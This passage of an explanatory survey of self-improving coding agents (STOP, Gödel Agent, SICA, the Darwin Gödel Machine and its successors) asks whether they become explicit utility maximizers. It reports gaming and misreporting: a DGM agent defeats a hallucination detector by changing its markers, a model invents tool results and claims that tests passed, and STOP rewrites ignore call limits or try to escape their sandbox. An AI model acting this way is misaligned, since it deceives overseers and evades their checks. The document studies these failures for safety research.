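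- Genetic algorithms keep a population of solutions, combine pairs of them and make random changes. Many of GPT-4's attempts changed random characters, which almost always breaks a program. The better ones had the language model make the changes.
- Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse solution, to avoid getting stuck, and does so less and less often.
- Another approach improved a program one function at a time.

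Zelikman and colleagues point out that this version of GPT-4 had training data only up to September 2021, before researchers published Tree of Thoughts, a well-known method that resembles the beam search. All of these techniques had long existed as general optimization methods, so GPT-4's contribution was to apply them to language model calls. Later edits were less ambitious and mostly refined an existing idea.

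One of GPT-4's programs computes a number for each solution it is holding, to decide which to work on next:

$$\text{score} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is how often the program has tried this solution and $N$ is the total number of tries. If the program has made ten tries, nine of a solution that scores 0.8 and one of a solution that scores 0.6, the first gets about 1.5 and the second about 2.7. The program works on the second, because one try gives less evidence of what a solution could lead to than nine tries do.

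### Whether an improver is an explicit maximizer

The improvers come close to meeting the definition of an explicit utility maximizer. They compute a utility for each candidate and return the one that scores highest, and different utilities would lead to different choices. In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues restate the whole method in terms of programs they call maximizers.

But an improver takes a utility function as an input and has none of its own. It looks for accurate programs when given the accuracy function for the parity task, and if it is then given the function for max-cut, it looks for good ways to split networks. It scores candidates by running them, so it doesn't have to predict anything, and it uses the scores only to choose among candidates that the language model has already written.

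More importantly, Zelikman and colleagues had already put the maximizing into the seed improver. GPT-4 then found better ways to search, and the formula above is a real addition because it uses computed numbers to choose what to do next. This is some evidence that self-editing can extend explicit scoring within a task, but STOP can't show that an agent without any scoring would add it.

Rewriting can also make a program a weaker maximizer. At its starting temperature, the simulated annealing program that GPT-4 wrote has a 74% chance ($e^{-0.3}$) of accepting a new solution that scores 0.3 lower than the current one. The program keeps only the last solution it accepted, so it can return a worse solution than one it has already scored.

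Zelikman and colleagues consider a program that returns itself when asked for the best possible maximizer. They note that, in theory, this stable program could equally well be a minimizer, because a program that always returns the worst candidate would pick a terrible successor, and a copy of itself might be one. They observe that only the seed biases the process toward maximizing.

When an improver maximizes, it maximizes the function it is given, including any mistakes in it. An early version of the parity score divided the number of matches between predictions and labels by the number of test cases. Some programs returned their predictions in an array of the wrong shape and scored over 1,000%. This can happen because Python's numerical library, given a column of 20 predictions and a row of 20 labels, compares every prediction with every label. About 200 of the 400 comparisons match by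 chance, and dividing by the 20 test cases gives 10, or 1,000%.

The same thing happened with limits on resources. When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the limit on calls to the model, programs that ignored it scored better, so the improver selected them. They also had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each generate 10,000 rewrites of the seed, to see how often the code would try to run outside its sandbox, the restricted environment it was meant to stay in. This happened in 0.42% of GPT-4's rewrites and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. A comment in the code warning against it made no significant difference. GPT-4's own comments typically gave efficiency as the reason, and its plans mentioned no harmful aim.

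### A rewrite that replaced the language model

Yin and colleagues report a more direct case, in which an agent added explicit search to its own code. They tested Gödel Agent, which edits itself while running, on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The agent first asked a language model for the answer. After six failed attempts to improve this method, it replaced the model call with a program that tries possible combinations until one makes 24, and its accuracy rose to 100%.

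The new code checks each result against a written goal, which works like a utility function that gives 24 a value of 1 and every other result 0. Within this one game, the code is a small explicit maximizer, and the language model no longer chooses the answer. But the goal came directly from the game's rules, and the search did not affect how the agent edited itself. In several other runs, Gödel Agent kept the language model and added code to verify its answers.

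Running Gödel Agent for 30 rounds of edits on four benchmarks costs about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search. But Gödel Agent makes many bad edits. In 100 trials on maths problems, performance dropped temporarily in 92, and 14 ended with an agent worse than the original. Another four stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it uses to improve itself.

### SICA: a coding agent that works on its own codebase

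STOP and Gödel Agent solve puzzles and exam questions. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, April 2025) presents SICA, which does ordinary programming work. The same agent that fixes bugs in the benchmark tasks also edits its own code, as another programming project, whereas Meta Agent Search uses a fixed meta-agent to design other agents.

The loop has three steps:

1. The outer loop runs the current version on a set of benchmarks and stores its code, scores, costs and times in an archive.
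2. It picks the version with the highest utility so far. That version studies the archive, chooses an improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The result becomes the current version, and the loop starts again.

A version that performs badly stays in the archive, where later versions can learn from it, but it does not write the next one.

Robeyns and colleagues print a log of one round of editing. A sub-agent (a helper that works on part of the job with its own prompt) first compares earlier versions and looks at the tasks where they did best and worst. It consults a reasoning model twice and recommends a feature. A second sub-agent writes the feature and its tests in about five and a half minutes. A third tries to check the feature by running the whole agent, but this takes too long. It tests only the new part instead and approves it.

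The first version had only basic tools for opening, closing and overwriting files and running shell commands. Most of the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the reasoning sub-agent used OpenAI's o3-mini. Another language model, the overseer, monitored the agent as it worked and could send it a message or cancel a stuck sub-agent.

The agent can edit all of this code, including the overseer, but not the model's weights. According to Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent*, a copy of the project's documentation, the program that runs the loop is outside the agent's folder, but the benchmark code is inside it. An agent could therefore try to raise its score by making the tests easier, unless the outer loop scores it with a clean copy of them.

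### What fifteen rounds of editing produced

The main run lasted 15 rounds and cost about $7,000. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose from 17% for the original agent to 53% for version 14, then fell to 51% for version 15. Scores rose less on the other three benchmarks. Accuracy on a file-editing test went from 82% to 94% by version 14, while competitive programming went from 65% to 67%. In a separate experiment on maths and science questions, the edits made little difference.

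Robeyns and colleagues list what each round added. Many of the edits concern how the agent changes files. The original agent had to rewrite a whole file to change one line, so the first edit added a tool that picks a suitable way to make each change. Later versions used diffs, which contain only the lines that differ. Version 9 added a symbol locator, which parses Python code into a tree and uses it to find where a function or variable is defined. Version 12 combined this with a fast text search that narrows the candidates first.

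These are the mundane edits we would expect if the tool answer is right. None of them adds a function that scores outcomes or a step that compares the expected results of different actions. The editing tool comes closest to a decision procedure because it picks a strategy based on the type of edit, but it only determines how to make a change the language model has already chosen.

The rise to 53% is too large to be luck, though the exact figure is less reliable. With 50 tasks, chance can easily move a score by 7 percentage points, and the last few versions scored 44%, 27%, 53% and 51%. The 53% is also the best of 16 results on the tasks used for selection, so it probably overstates how well version 14 would do on new tasks.

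The starting score was probably too low as well. Robeyns and colleagues stopped each attempt after five minutes, and they think this kept the original agent from doing as well as its language model allowed. Much of the early improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing, which matters less when an agent has plenty of time. The researchers also had trouble getting the agent to come up with good ideas. A run that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, often kept producing variations of it.

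### Where SICA's utility function is used

SICA has a written utility function. If $p_{\text{score}}$ is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, $p_{\text{cost}}$ the cost in dollars and $p_{\text{time}}$ the time in seconds, then

$$U = 0.5\,p_{\text{score}} + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{p_{\text{cost}}}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{p_{\text{time}}}{300}\right)\right)$$

Half of the utility comes from solving tasks, a quarter from being cheap and a quarter from being fast. If the agent runs out of time on a problem, its utility for that problem is halved.

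The original agent scored 0.17 on SWE-bench Verified, at an average cost of $1.91 and an average time of 130.2 seconds. Its utility is 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.809 + 0.25 × 0.566, or about 0.43. An agent that immediately gave up on every task would solve none of them but would get full marks for cost and time, for a utility of 0.50.

| Agent | SWE-bench score | Cost | Time | $U$ from SWE-bench score | $U$ from average of all four scores |
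|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.17 | $1.91 | 130.2 s | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Version 14 | 0.53 | $2.20 | 117.1 s | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Idle agent | 0 | $0 | 0 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The SWE-bench column is only an illustration, because the costs and times are averages over all four benchmarks. The original agent still ranks above the idle one when the score is also averaged over all four. The calculation also omits the timeout penalty.

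The formula can rank versions differently from the SWE-bench score. Version 4 raised that score from 22% to 38%, but it cost more and took longer than version 3. Its utility, calculated from all four scores, is about 0.57, compared with 0.60 for version 3.

Robeyns and colleagues state that "this numerical score is only used to pick the next meta agent" and the code the next round starts from. The utility function is therefore part of the outer loop. The agent can read its costs and running times in the archive, and some of its edits were meant to reduce them, but it doesn't choose its actions by calculating $U$.

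An agent that calculated expected utility would, before starting a task, compare the expected utility of trying with the 0.50 it could get by stopping at once. At the original agent's average cost and time, trying has an expected utility of $0.5p + 0.34$, where $p$ is the chance of success, so the agent would attempt only tasks with $p$ above about 31%. It would abandon many of the harder SWE-bench tasks without reading the code. Selection might eventually favour versions that give up on hopeless tasks, but a line in a prompt could produce that behaviour without any calculation of utility.

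SICA does have a tool for giving up early. According to its prompt, the overseer should tell the agent to exit if the task has become untenable after several failed attempts and the agent seems to be repeating itself. The overseer is a language model that judges whether these conditions are met, and its prompt includes no instruction to estimate the value of stopping.

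## The Darwin Gödel Machine: benchmark tests in place of proofs

In SICA, only the highest-scoring version so far writes the next one, and a run that began with a poor idea often stayed close to it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, that can build on almost any earlier version. They released it in May 2025, a month after SICA, and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

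The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) rewrites its own code, as Schmidhuber's machine would, but it tests the results on a benchmark instead of looking for a proof. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice. They give the example of a new testing tool, which might help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another.

### One round of the search

The DGM starts from a single coding agent with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. On SWE-bench Verified, a round goes like this:

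1. The outer loop picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that have high scores and few children.
2. OpenAI's o1, a model separate from the agent, reads the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the parent's code and the benchmark's own tests for that task. It proposes one feature and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adds the feature to its own code. The result is the child.
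4. The outer loop tests the child on 10 tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more. If it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it gets another 140, for a total of 200.
5. The child joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase. Otherwise the outer loop discards it.

The acceptance rule in step 5 does not depend on the score, so a child that solves fewer tasks than its parent stays in the archive. A Gödel machine could also accept a temporarily worse version, but only after proving that this would lead to better results later. The DGM keeps weak versions in case they turn out to be useful. The ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent include two that scored below their own parents.

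The score matters in step 1. If an agent solves a fraction $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ children that can edit code, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

The first factor rises steeply around a score of 0.5, and the second falls with each working child. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
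|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

A has the best score, but B is more likely to be chosen as a parent because no agent has been built from it yet. Even C is occasionally chosen. Only agents with a perfect score are excluded.

### What the agent can't edit

The agent can change its own Python code, which contains its tools, prompts and workflow. It can't change the model weights, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents and filling the archive. In the released code, the outer loop is in a separate file from the agent. Zhang and colleagues kept the search rules fixed because their computing budget was limited, but note that an agent could in principle edit these too.

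The step that generates ideas is also fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026), which presents a successor to the DGM, points out that people wrote this step by hand for coding benchmarks, and that this limits how well the DGM can improve itself at anything else.

The outer loop uses the benchmark score as a utility function over agents. The agent's own instructions are to solve the current problem, whether that means fixing a bug or adding a new feature to itself.

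### Results and ablations

The researchers ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each benchmark, creating one new agent per iteration. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The SWE-bench score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best verified open-source agent at the time scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks.

The other benchmark, Polyglot, has programming exercises in several languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the 50 tasks were no easier for it. Selection probably inflated the best agent's 38.0%, as with SICA's 53%, so 30.7% is the better estimate.

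Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the system, known as ablations, to find out which parts matter:

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far, as SICA does | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

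Without the archive, the DGM made almost no progress. One bad edit made later improvements harder, and the system couldn't go back to an earlier agent.

The version with a fixed editor tests how much self-improvement contributes, because better agents never do the editing. It still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so letting agents edit themselves accounts for somewhat over a third of the gain. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the ten-point gap there is unlikely to be luck, assuming the fixed-editor version varies about as much. The gap on SWE-bench is similar, but the repeated runs didn't cover that benchmark.

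A later result raises doubts about how much the benchmark tests contribute. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, reran the DGM on 60 tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and it improved an agent from 60.0% to 86.7%. Their method, ELITE, reached 85.6% without using benchmark results during the search. In each round of ELITE, a language model proposes several features and adds each one to a separate copy of the same parent. The model then reads the resulting programs and combines the compatible changes into one child. Scripts check only that the child works as a program.

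The two final scores differ by less than one task. In this setting, an outer loop with no performance score to maximize did about as well as one with a score. But the scripts were essential. Performance collapsed when Ren, Rong and colleagues removed the checks for broken programs.

### Whether the rewrites added explicit maximization

Zhang and colleagues print the code changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent. There were six, in this order:

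| Rewrite | Who or what chooses afterwards |
|---|---|
| Reject a solution that is empty or changes only test files, and try again up to a limit of three attempts | A yes-or-no rule decides whether to retry |
| View selected lines of a file | The language model |
| Replace one piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file | The language model |
| Summarize old messages when the conversation gets too long | The language model |
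| Produce up to three solutions and run the project's existing tests on each | A language model picks the solution |
| Show earlier solutions and their test scores to the next attempt, and submit the highest-scoring solution | A numerical score picks the solution, and a language model only breaks ties |

The first five rewrites don't move the agent toward explicit maximization. The new editing tools help the model carry out its decisions, and the summaries let it keep working on long tasks. The retry rule takes one decision away from the model but doesn't rank anything. The fifth rewrite computes a test score for each solution but only records it in the log.

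The sixth does make the agent a small explicit maximizer within each task. If three solutions have test scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, the code discards the first and asks a model to choose between the other two. Changing the scores could change what the agent submits. This is partial evidence that self-rewriting agents become explicit utility maximizers, and it is notable because the previous version left the same choice to a model.

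The Polyglot run produced a similar routine. After the first rewrite in its best agent's lineage, the agent makes up to three attempts at a task, sees the earlier test results before each retry, and prefers the successful attempt that passes the most tests. The similarity between two searches on different benchmarks suggests that selection favours explicit scoring when an agent can easily run tests.

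In both agents, the routine only runs and scores finished candidates, as STOP's improvers do, so the language model still decides which files to read, what to change and when to stop. In the SWE-bench agent, the rewrite used two functions that the designers' starting code already imported, one that turns a test report into a score and another that asks a model to break ties.

The absence of anything more ambitious is weaker evidence for the tool answer than it looks, because the prompt for o1 steers the search toward tools and away from code that makes decisions for the model. The prompt is a request for improvements to general coding ability, with better or new tools as an example. It includes a warning against workflows that force the agent to use a particular tool, on the grounds that the agent is already good at choosing. A neutral prompt might have led to more explicit scoring, though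 nobody has shown that it would.

### The tool-use hallucination experiment

In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running as a DGM agent, sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log it reported that six database tests had passed, though it had run none of them. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which built the system with a university lab, the agent later read such logs and wrongly concluded that its changes had passed. Zhang and colleagues tried to use the DGM itself to stop these false tool calls.

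The researchers replaced the benchmark score with a score for avoiding these hallucinations. They tested each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, assuming that an agent that hallucinates in one task will probably do so in others.

To detect hallucinations, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. If the model imitated a tool call in its own text, it would tend to copy the markers, so a checking function searched the model's text for them. The researchers hid this function from the agent while it edited itself. The agent could see the code that added the markers, but they instructed it not to change them.

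An agent could earn up to 1 point on each task for having no detected hallucinations. If it had none, it could earn up to 2 points by also using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

The DGM ran for 150 iterations and produced two notable agents:

- Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors first improved the records of tool use, so that the agent could tell real calls from invented ones. Later versions tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented call from the text when the records showed that no tool had run.
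- Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rewrites. The second one replaced the markers with a different format for recording tool calls. The model could still invent tool calls, but the checking function no longer found any markers, so it reported no hallucinations.

The agent couldn't edit the scoring function, which was outside it, but it could still fake the score because the function relied on a record that the agent's own code produced. Everitt and colleagues' chess agent could fake its wins in much the same way. A safer design would have the outer loop record the tool calls itself. The researchers caught the problem, and Sakana AI says it was easy to find because the archive preserves every code change.

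Agent 114's result doesn't show that it had adopted the score as its own goal. Its code didn't contain or compute the score, and the agent couldn't read the scoring function. The comment next to the change describes it as a switch to a structured format. The model may have meant to defeat the detector, or it may have been tidying up the records and ignored an instruction. Selection would treat both cases the same way. If enough agents make enough edits, one of them may break the detector by accident, and that agent will get the top score.

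Choices that changed with the score before any selection took place would be better evidence that the agent had adopted a goal. Zhang and colleagues found a hint of this, since this kind of cheating happened more often when the agent could see the checking functions. A model that can read a test may well write code to satisfy it. Even so, the aim would come from the model's assigned task and its weights, and the agent's code would still contain no utility function.

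Such empty gains are common when agents repeatedly optimize code. An appendix to *SpecBench* (2026) reports experiments in which 73.8% of optimizations on one benchmark and 46.8% on another raised the visible score without any gain on the tasks the researchers had held back.

### Unsafe versions that old scores keep in use

An outer loop can also preserve bad behaviour when nobody tampers with the score. The DGM tests each new agent when it is created and then relies on the stored result. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the conditions that produced such a result change.

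Their programs check whether a request has permission. A full check takes 12 units of work, while looking up the version number of an access token takes 1. A language model edits the programs to reduce that work. A natural edit is to record that a token had permission and repeat the full check only if its version number changes. This edit passes all the original tests.

The researchers then changed the rules so that permission could also depend on something else, such as a grant from another account. Revoking that grant cancels the permission but leaves the token's version number unchanged, so a program that relies on the version number keeps taking actions that are no longer allowed. The original program still works correctly because it does the full check every time.

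The experiment covered 48 search histories. Half used three functions copied unchanged from the DGM, for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring. The other half used another system, OpenEvolve. A fixed model did the editing instead of the programs editing themselves, so this was not a full run of the DGM.

In 22 of the 48 histories, the old scores kept an unsafe program in use through iteration 100, even though each of those archives contained a correct program. In one DGM history, the unsafe program dated from iteration 3, and correct ones had been available since iteration 9. When the researchers retested the archive under the new rules, the loop switched to a correct program before the model made another edit.

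| After 60 edits | Unsafe, original tests | Unsafe, new combinations of events |
|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 of 48 | 25 of 48 |
| Refreshed scores | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |

The three remaining failures show that even a fresh score misses faults the tests don't cover. One program stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a change in permissions, checking request A updated the shared number, and the program then treated its outdated decision about request B as current. The refreshed tests never combined events in this way, so selection did not favor programs without the fault.

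A failure can persist even after the tests detect it. Some loops keep the current program when every proposed replacement fails, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues found 14 cases in which this left an unsafe program running. Restoring the original program made all 14 safe.

Which program a model edits also matters. Three weaker models made six rounds of repairs to 42 unsafe programs. When they edited the current program, 14 were still unsafe at the end, compared with 1 when they went back to the original. Two stronger models repaired nearly all of them either way.

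The programs could be kept safe without giving up the savings. In a larger experiment with 288 histories, one method ran the full set of tests on every candidate from the start. All 288 final programs were correct, and they cost 43.4% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of the tests.

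## Huxley-Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and Red Queen Gödel Machine: editing the improver and the evaluator

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), people wrote three parts that the agents can't edit: the rule for choosing parents, the step that proposes each change, and the test that scores the result. Three later systems each change one of these parts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine has a new rule for choosing parents, though its agents still can't edit it. In Hyperagents, the agents can rewrite the step that proposes changes. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, they can also rewrite some of the evaluators that score them. None of the three systems changes the foundation model's weights.

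### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that agents that are good at fixing bugs will have good descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found that a DGM agent's own score correlates only weakly with the best score any of its descendants reached. The correlation was 0.29 on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 0.38 on Polyglot.

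Their system, HGM, is named after the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "clade" for a common ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the expected utility of the agent that the search would finally pick from its clade:

$$\text{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[U(\text{agent finally picked from the clade of } a)\big]$$

Nobody can know this value while the search is still running, so HGM estimates it with the pooled success rate of the agent and its descendants:

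$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed in the clade}}{\text{tests taken in the clade}}$$

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants solve 40 of 120, for a pooled rate of 70/180, or 0.39. Agent B solves 24 of 60 and its descendants solve 90 of 120, for a pooled rate of 114/180, or 0.63. HGM would favor building on B, even though A itself scored higher.

HGM chooses which agent to edit by Thompson sampling, because always taking the highest rate would neglect agents with few tests. It draws a random number for each agent from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + passes and 1 + failures, and edits the agent with the highest draw. With 180 tests in each clade, A almost never beats B. A new agent that has passed one test and failed one beats B about 30% of the time, because two tests leave a lot of uncertainty. As the budget runs out, HGM narrows the distributions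 to concentrate on clades that have done well.

The pooled rate is an average, while CMP depends on the best agent in the clade. Suppose one clade has two agents that pass 54 and 6 of their 60 tests, and another has two that pass 33 of 60 each. The second clade has the higher pooled rate (0.55 against 0.50), even though the first contains the best agent. HGM reduces this problem by giving more tests to agents that do well. If the first clade's better agent had taken 100 tests and its weaker one 10, at the same pass rates, the clade's pooled rate would be 91/110, or 0.83.

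Wang and colleagues found that the pooled rate predicted the success of an agent's best descendant much better than the agent's own score did, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. They left the best descendant's branch out of each estimate so that the estimate didn't include the success it was meant to predict. These correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the correlation on SWE-bench was only 0.51, compared with 0.41 for the DGM and 0.44 for SICA.

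HGM also separates creating agents from testing them. The DGM gives every new agent at least ten tests, but HGM runs one test at a time and can drop an agent that fails the first few. It creates a new agent whenever $N^{0.6}$ is at least the number of agents, where $N$ is the number of tests so far. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

### The link to the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that an oracle for CMP, meaning a source that always gives its true value, is enough to implement a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that:

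- only the score of the final agent matters, with no rewards along the way;
- tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or what happened before;
- the machine knows its utility function, and searching for proofs costs nothing;
- the budget is finite and known, and each self-rewrite uses exactly one unit of it.

In this setting, the machine must keep either a parent agent or its child. It can't return to a discarded agent, so every agent it can still reach descends from the one it keeps. The CMP of that agent is therefore the full value of keeping it. A Gödel machine would keep the agent with the higher CMP, and the oracle provides that information in place of a proof.

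*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* calls these assumptions reasonable, but they remove most of what makes a Gödel machine hard to build. Schmidhuber's machine has one lifetime, uses part of it on proofs and needs true axioms about the world. The oracle would also have to predict how the rest of the search will go. No similar theorem covers the pooled success rate, so HGM doesn't have the Gödel machine's guarantee. The theorem only gives a good reason to estimate CMP instead of relying on current scores.

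### What the new selection rule achieved

Wang and colleagues gave HGM, the DGM and SICA the same starting agent and a budget of 800 tests each:

| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

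HGM's lead over the DGM on SWE-bench is only two tasks, which could easily be luck. The saving in computer time is much larger, but some of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel rather than from using clades.

A longer run used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the best agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that the search had not used. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent. All three used GPT-5 mini. Running the same evolved code with the larger GPT-5 raised the score to 48.8%, a bigger gain than the search had produced.

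HGM's outer loop is closer to an explicit utility maximizer than the DGM's, because it chooses which agent to edit by estimating how much utility the choice will eventually lead to. HGM's agents are no closer to being explicit utility maximizers than the DGM's agents are. The most unusual rewrite that Wang and colleagues describe makes an agent carry out several self-edits in response to one instruction. They say this agent can be viewed as self-motivated, but a loop that keeps editing until the errors are gone would behave the same way.

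### Hyperagents: rewriting the part that proposes changes

A DGM agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself, because self-editing is a coding task. This isn't true of other kinds of tasks. *Hyperagents*, first released in March 2026 and revised that November, gives the example of an agent that learns to write better poems but doesn't thereby learn to improve its own code.

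The system combines a task agent and a meta-agent in a single program, called a hyperagent. The meta-agent can edit the whole program, including itself. Both agents start out very simple. At first, the task agent just passes the task to a language model and returns the answer. The meta-agent is prompted to modify any part of the codebase and is given the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left. The archive and the rule for choosing parents are much like the DGM's.

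An appendix sets out exactly what agents can change:

| Editable | Fixed |
|---|---|
| Prompts and tools | The foundation model |
| Memory and logging | The tasks and the evaluator |
| Error handling and the parsing of answers | The number of rounds |
| Control flow, and how often the program calls the model | The rule for choosing parents, except in one experiment |

One test task was to predict whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper. Over five runs, median accuracy on held-out papers rose from 0% to 71%. The first agent scored 0% only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. A later version that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so the real gain in judgement is probably closer to 20 points. The original DGM scored 0%, and a DGM that the researchers had adapted to the task by hand scored 59%, a difference from 71% that was not statistically significant.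 The same runs also improved an agent that designs rewards for training robots.

Editing the meta-agent mattered a great deal here. When the first meta-agent did all the editing, median accuracy stayed at 0%. By contrast, the DGM with a fixed editor still achieved more than half of the full DGM's gain on coding tasks.

### The records that meta-agents built

Several of the new features help the meta-agent decide what to change next. One is a performance tracker that stores each version's score and compares the average of the last five with that of the previous five. Another is a memory file where the meta-agent records what it has learned. In one entry, it noted that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, while version 64 was better balanced but slightly less accurate, and it planned to combine them. Two versions later, accuracy had fallen to 52% because the reviewer was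 accepting 94% of papers. The meta-agent recorded that it had overcorrected and wrote stricter rules for rejection.

The meta-agent wasn't told to build a tracker or a memory. But it had access to the old results and the number of rounds left, and programmers often build such tools, so a language model might well produce them.

The tracker puts benchmark scores inside the agent's program, where they can influence its edits. This meets part of the standard for an explicit utility maximizer, because different scores could lead to different choices. But a language model chooses what to do based on the records. The program doesn't predict the score of each possible edit and pick the highest.

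### Moving a meta-agent to mathematics grading

To test whether the meta-agents had learned something general, the researchers moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level math problems. From each earlier run on papers and robots, they took a hyperagent whose descendants had improved a lot within a few edits. They kept its meta-agent fixed and had it produce new task agents for 50 rounds.

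| Taken from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points | 0 to 13 |
| Task agent only | 10 points | 0 to 56 |
| Meta-agent only | 62 points | 55 to 66 |
| Both | 63 points | 54 to 63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta-agent. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM gained nothing when the researchers moved them in the same way.

These gains also start from an agent that scored 0% because it used the wrong format. Even a grader that gave every solution the same mark would do better, so a meta-agent that had learned to check the format could quickly make much of the gain. The advantage also shrank in longer runs where the meta-agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 64% and runs that began from scratch reached 61%, which was not a significant difference. The experiments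 therefore show that a transferred meta-agent produces a good grader faster, but they don't show that its final grader is better.

In another run, the system started from ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader, and used a transferred meta-agent. The grader's accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

### Letting agents choose the parents

In one preliminary experiment, agents could also edit the rule for choosing parents. The rule started as a random choice, and the newest agent's version of the rule chose the next parents. In all five runs, the agents soon replaced random choice with a formula like this:

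$$\text{score} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\text{all children}+1)}{\text{own children}+1}}$$

The formula adds a bonus for agents with few children, much as the formula GPT-4 wrote in the STOP experiments favours solutions that have been tried only a few times. The constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and increased exploration when progress stalled.

The average test score across papers and robots was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 with the editable rule and 0.53 with the human-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

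This is some of the better evidence that self-rewriting agents become explicit utility maximizers. The agents started with a rule that contained no scoring and wrote one that computes a number for each option and often picks the highest. These numbers also determine how the search proceeds, whereas the scoring routine that the DGM's agents wrote only determines which bug fix to submit. The evidence is still partial. The researchers had provided a separate function for choosing parents, which is an obvious place for a formula, and the formula ranks versions of the agent using scores from the fixed evaluator. It doesn't affect how an agent reviews a paper or decides what to edit.

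*Hyperagents* concludes that its results do not show unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The experiments used fixed tasks, fixed evaluators and frozen models, and improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. The researchers also counted rounds instead of computation, so an evolved agent could gain just by calling the model more often. In paper review, accuracy means agreement with past human decisions, some of which the model may have memorized.

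### Red Queen Gödel Machine: replacing the evaluator

A fixed evaluator can stop being useful once agents learn to satisfy it. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, saw this happen with an AI that writes scientific papers and another that reviews them. With a fixed reviewer, the writer eventually got all 75 of its validation papers accepted, so acceptances could no longer show whether one writer was better than another.

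The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) improves the reviewers along with the writers. Its name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use "Red Queen" to describe species that must keep evolving because their competitors do.

RQGM combines HGM's search with editable programs like hyperagents. Each version in the archive is a workspace that contains task agents, evaluators and a meta-agent that can edit all of them. The search for better writers goes like this:

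1. The outer loop freezes one reviewer, which grades the papers of every writer until the next checkpoint. The period between two checkpoints is called an epoch.
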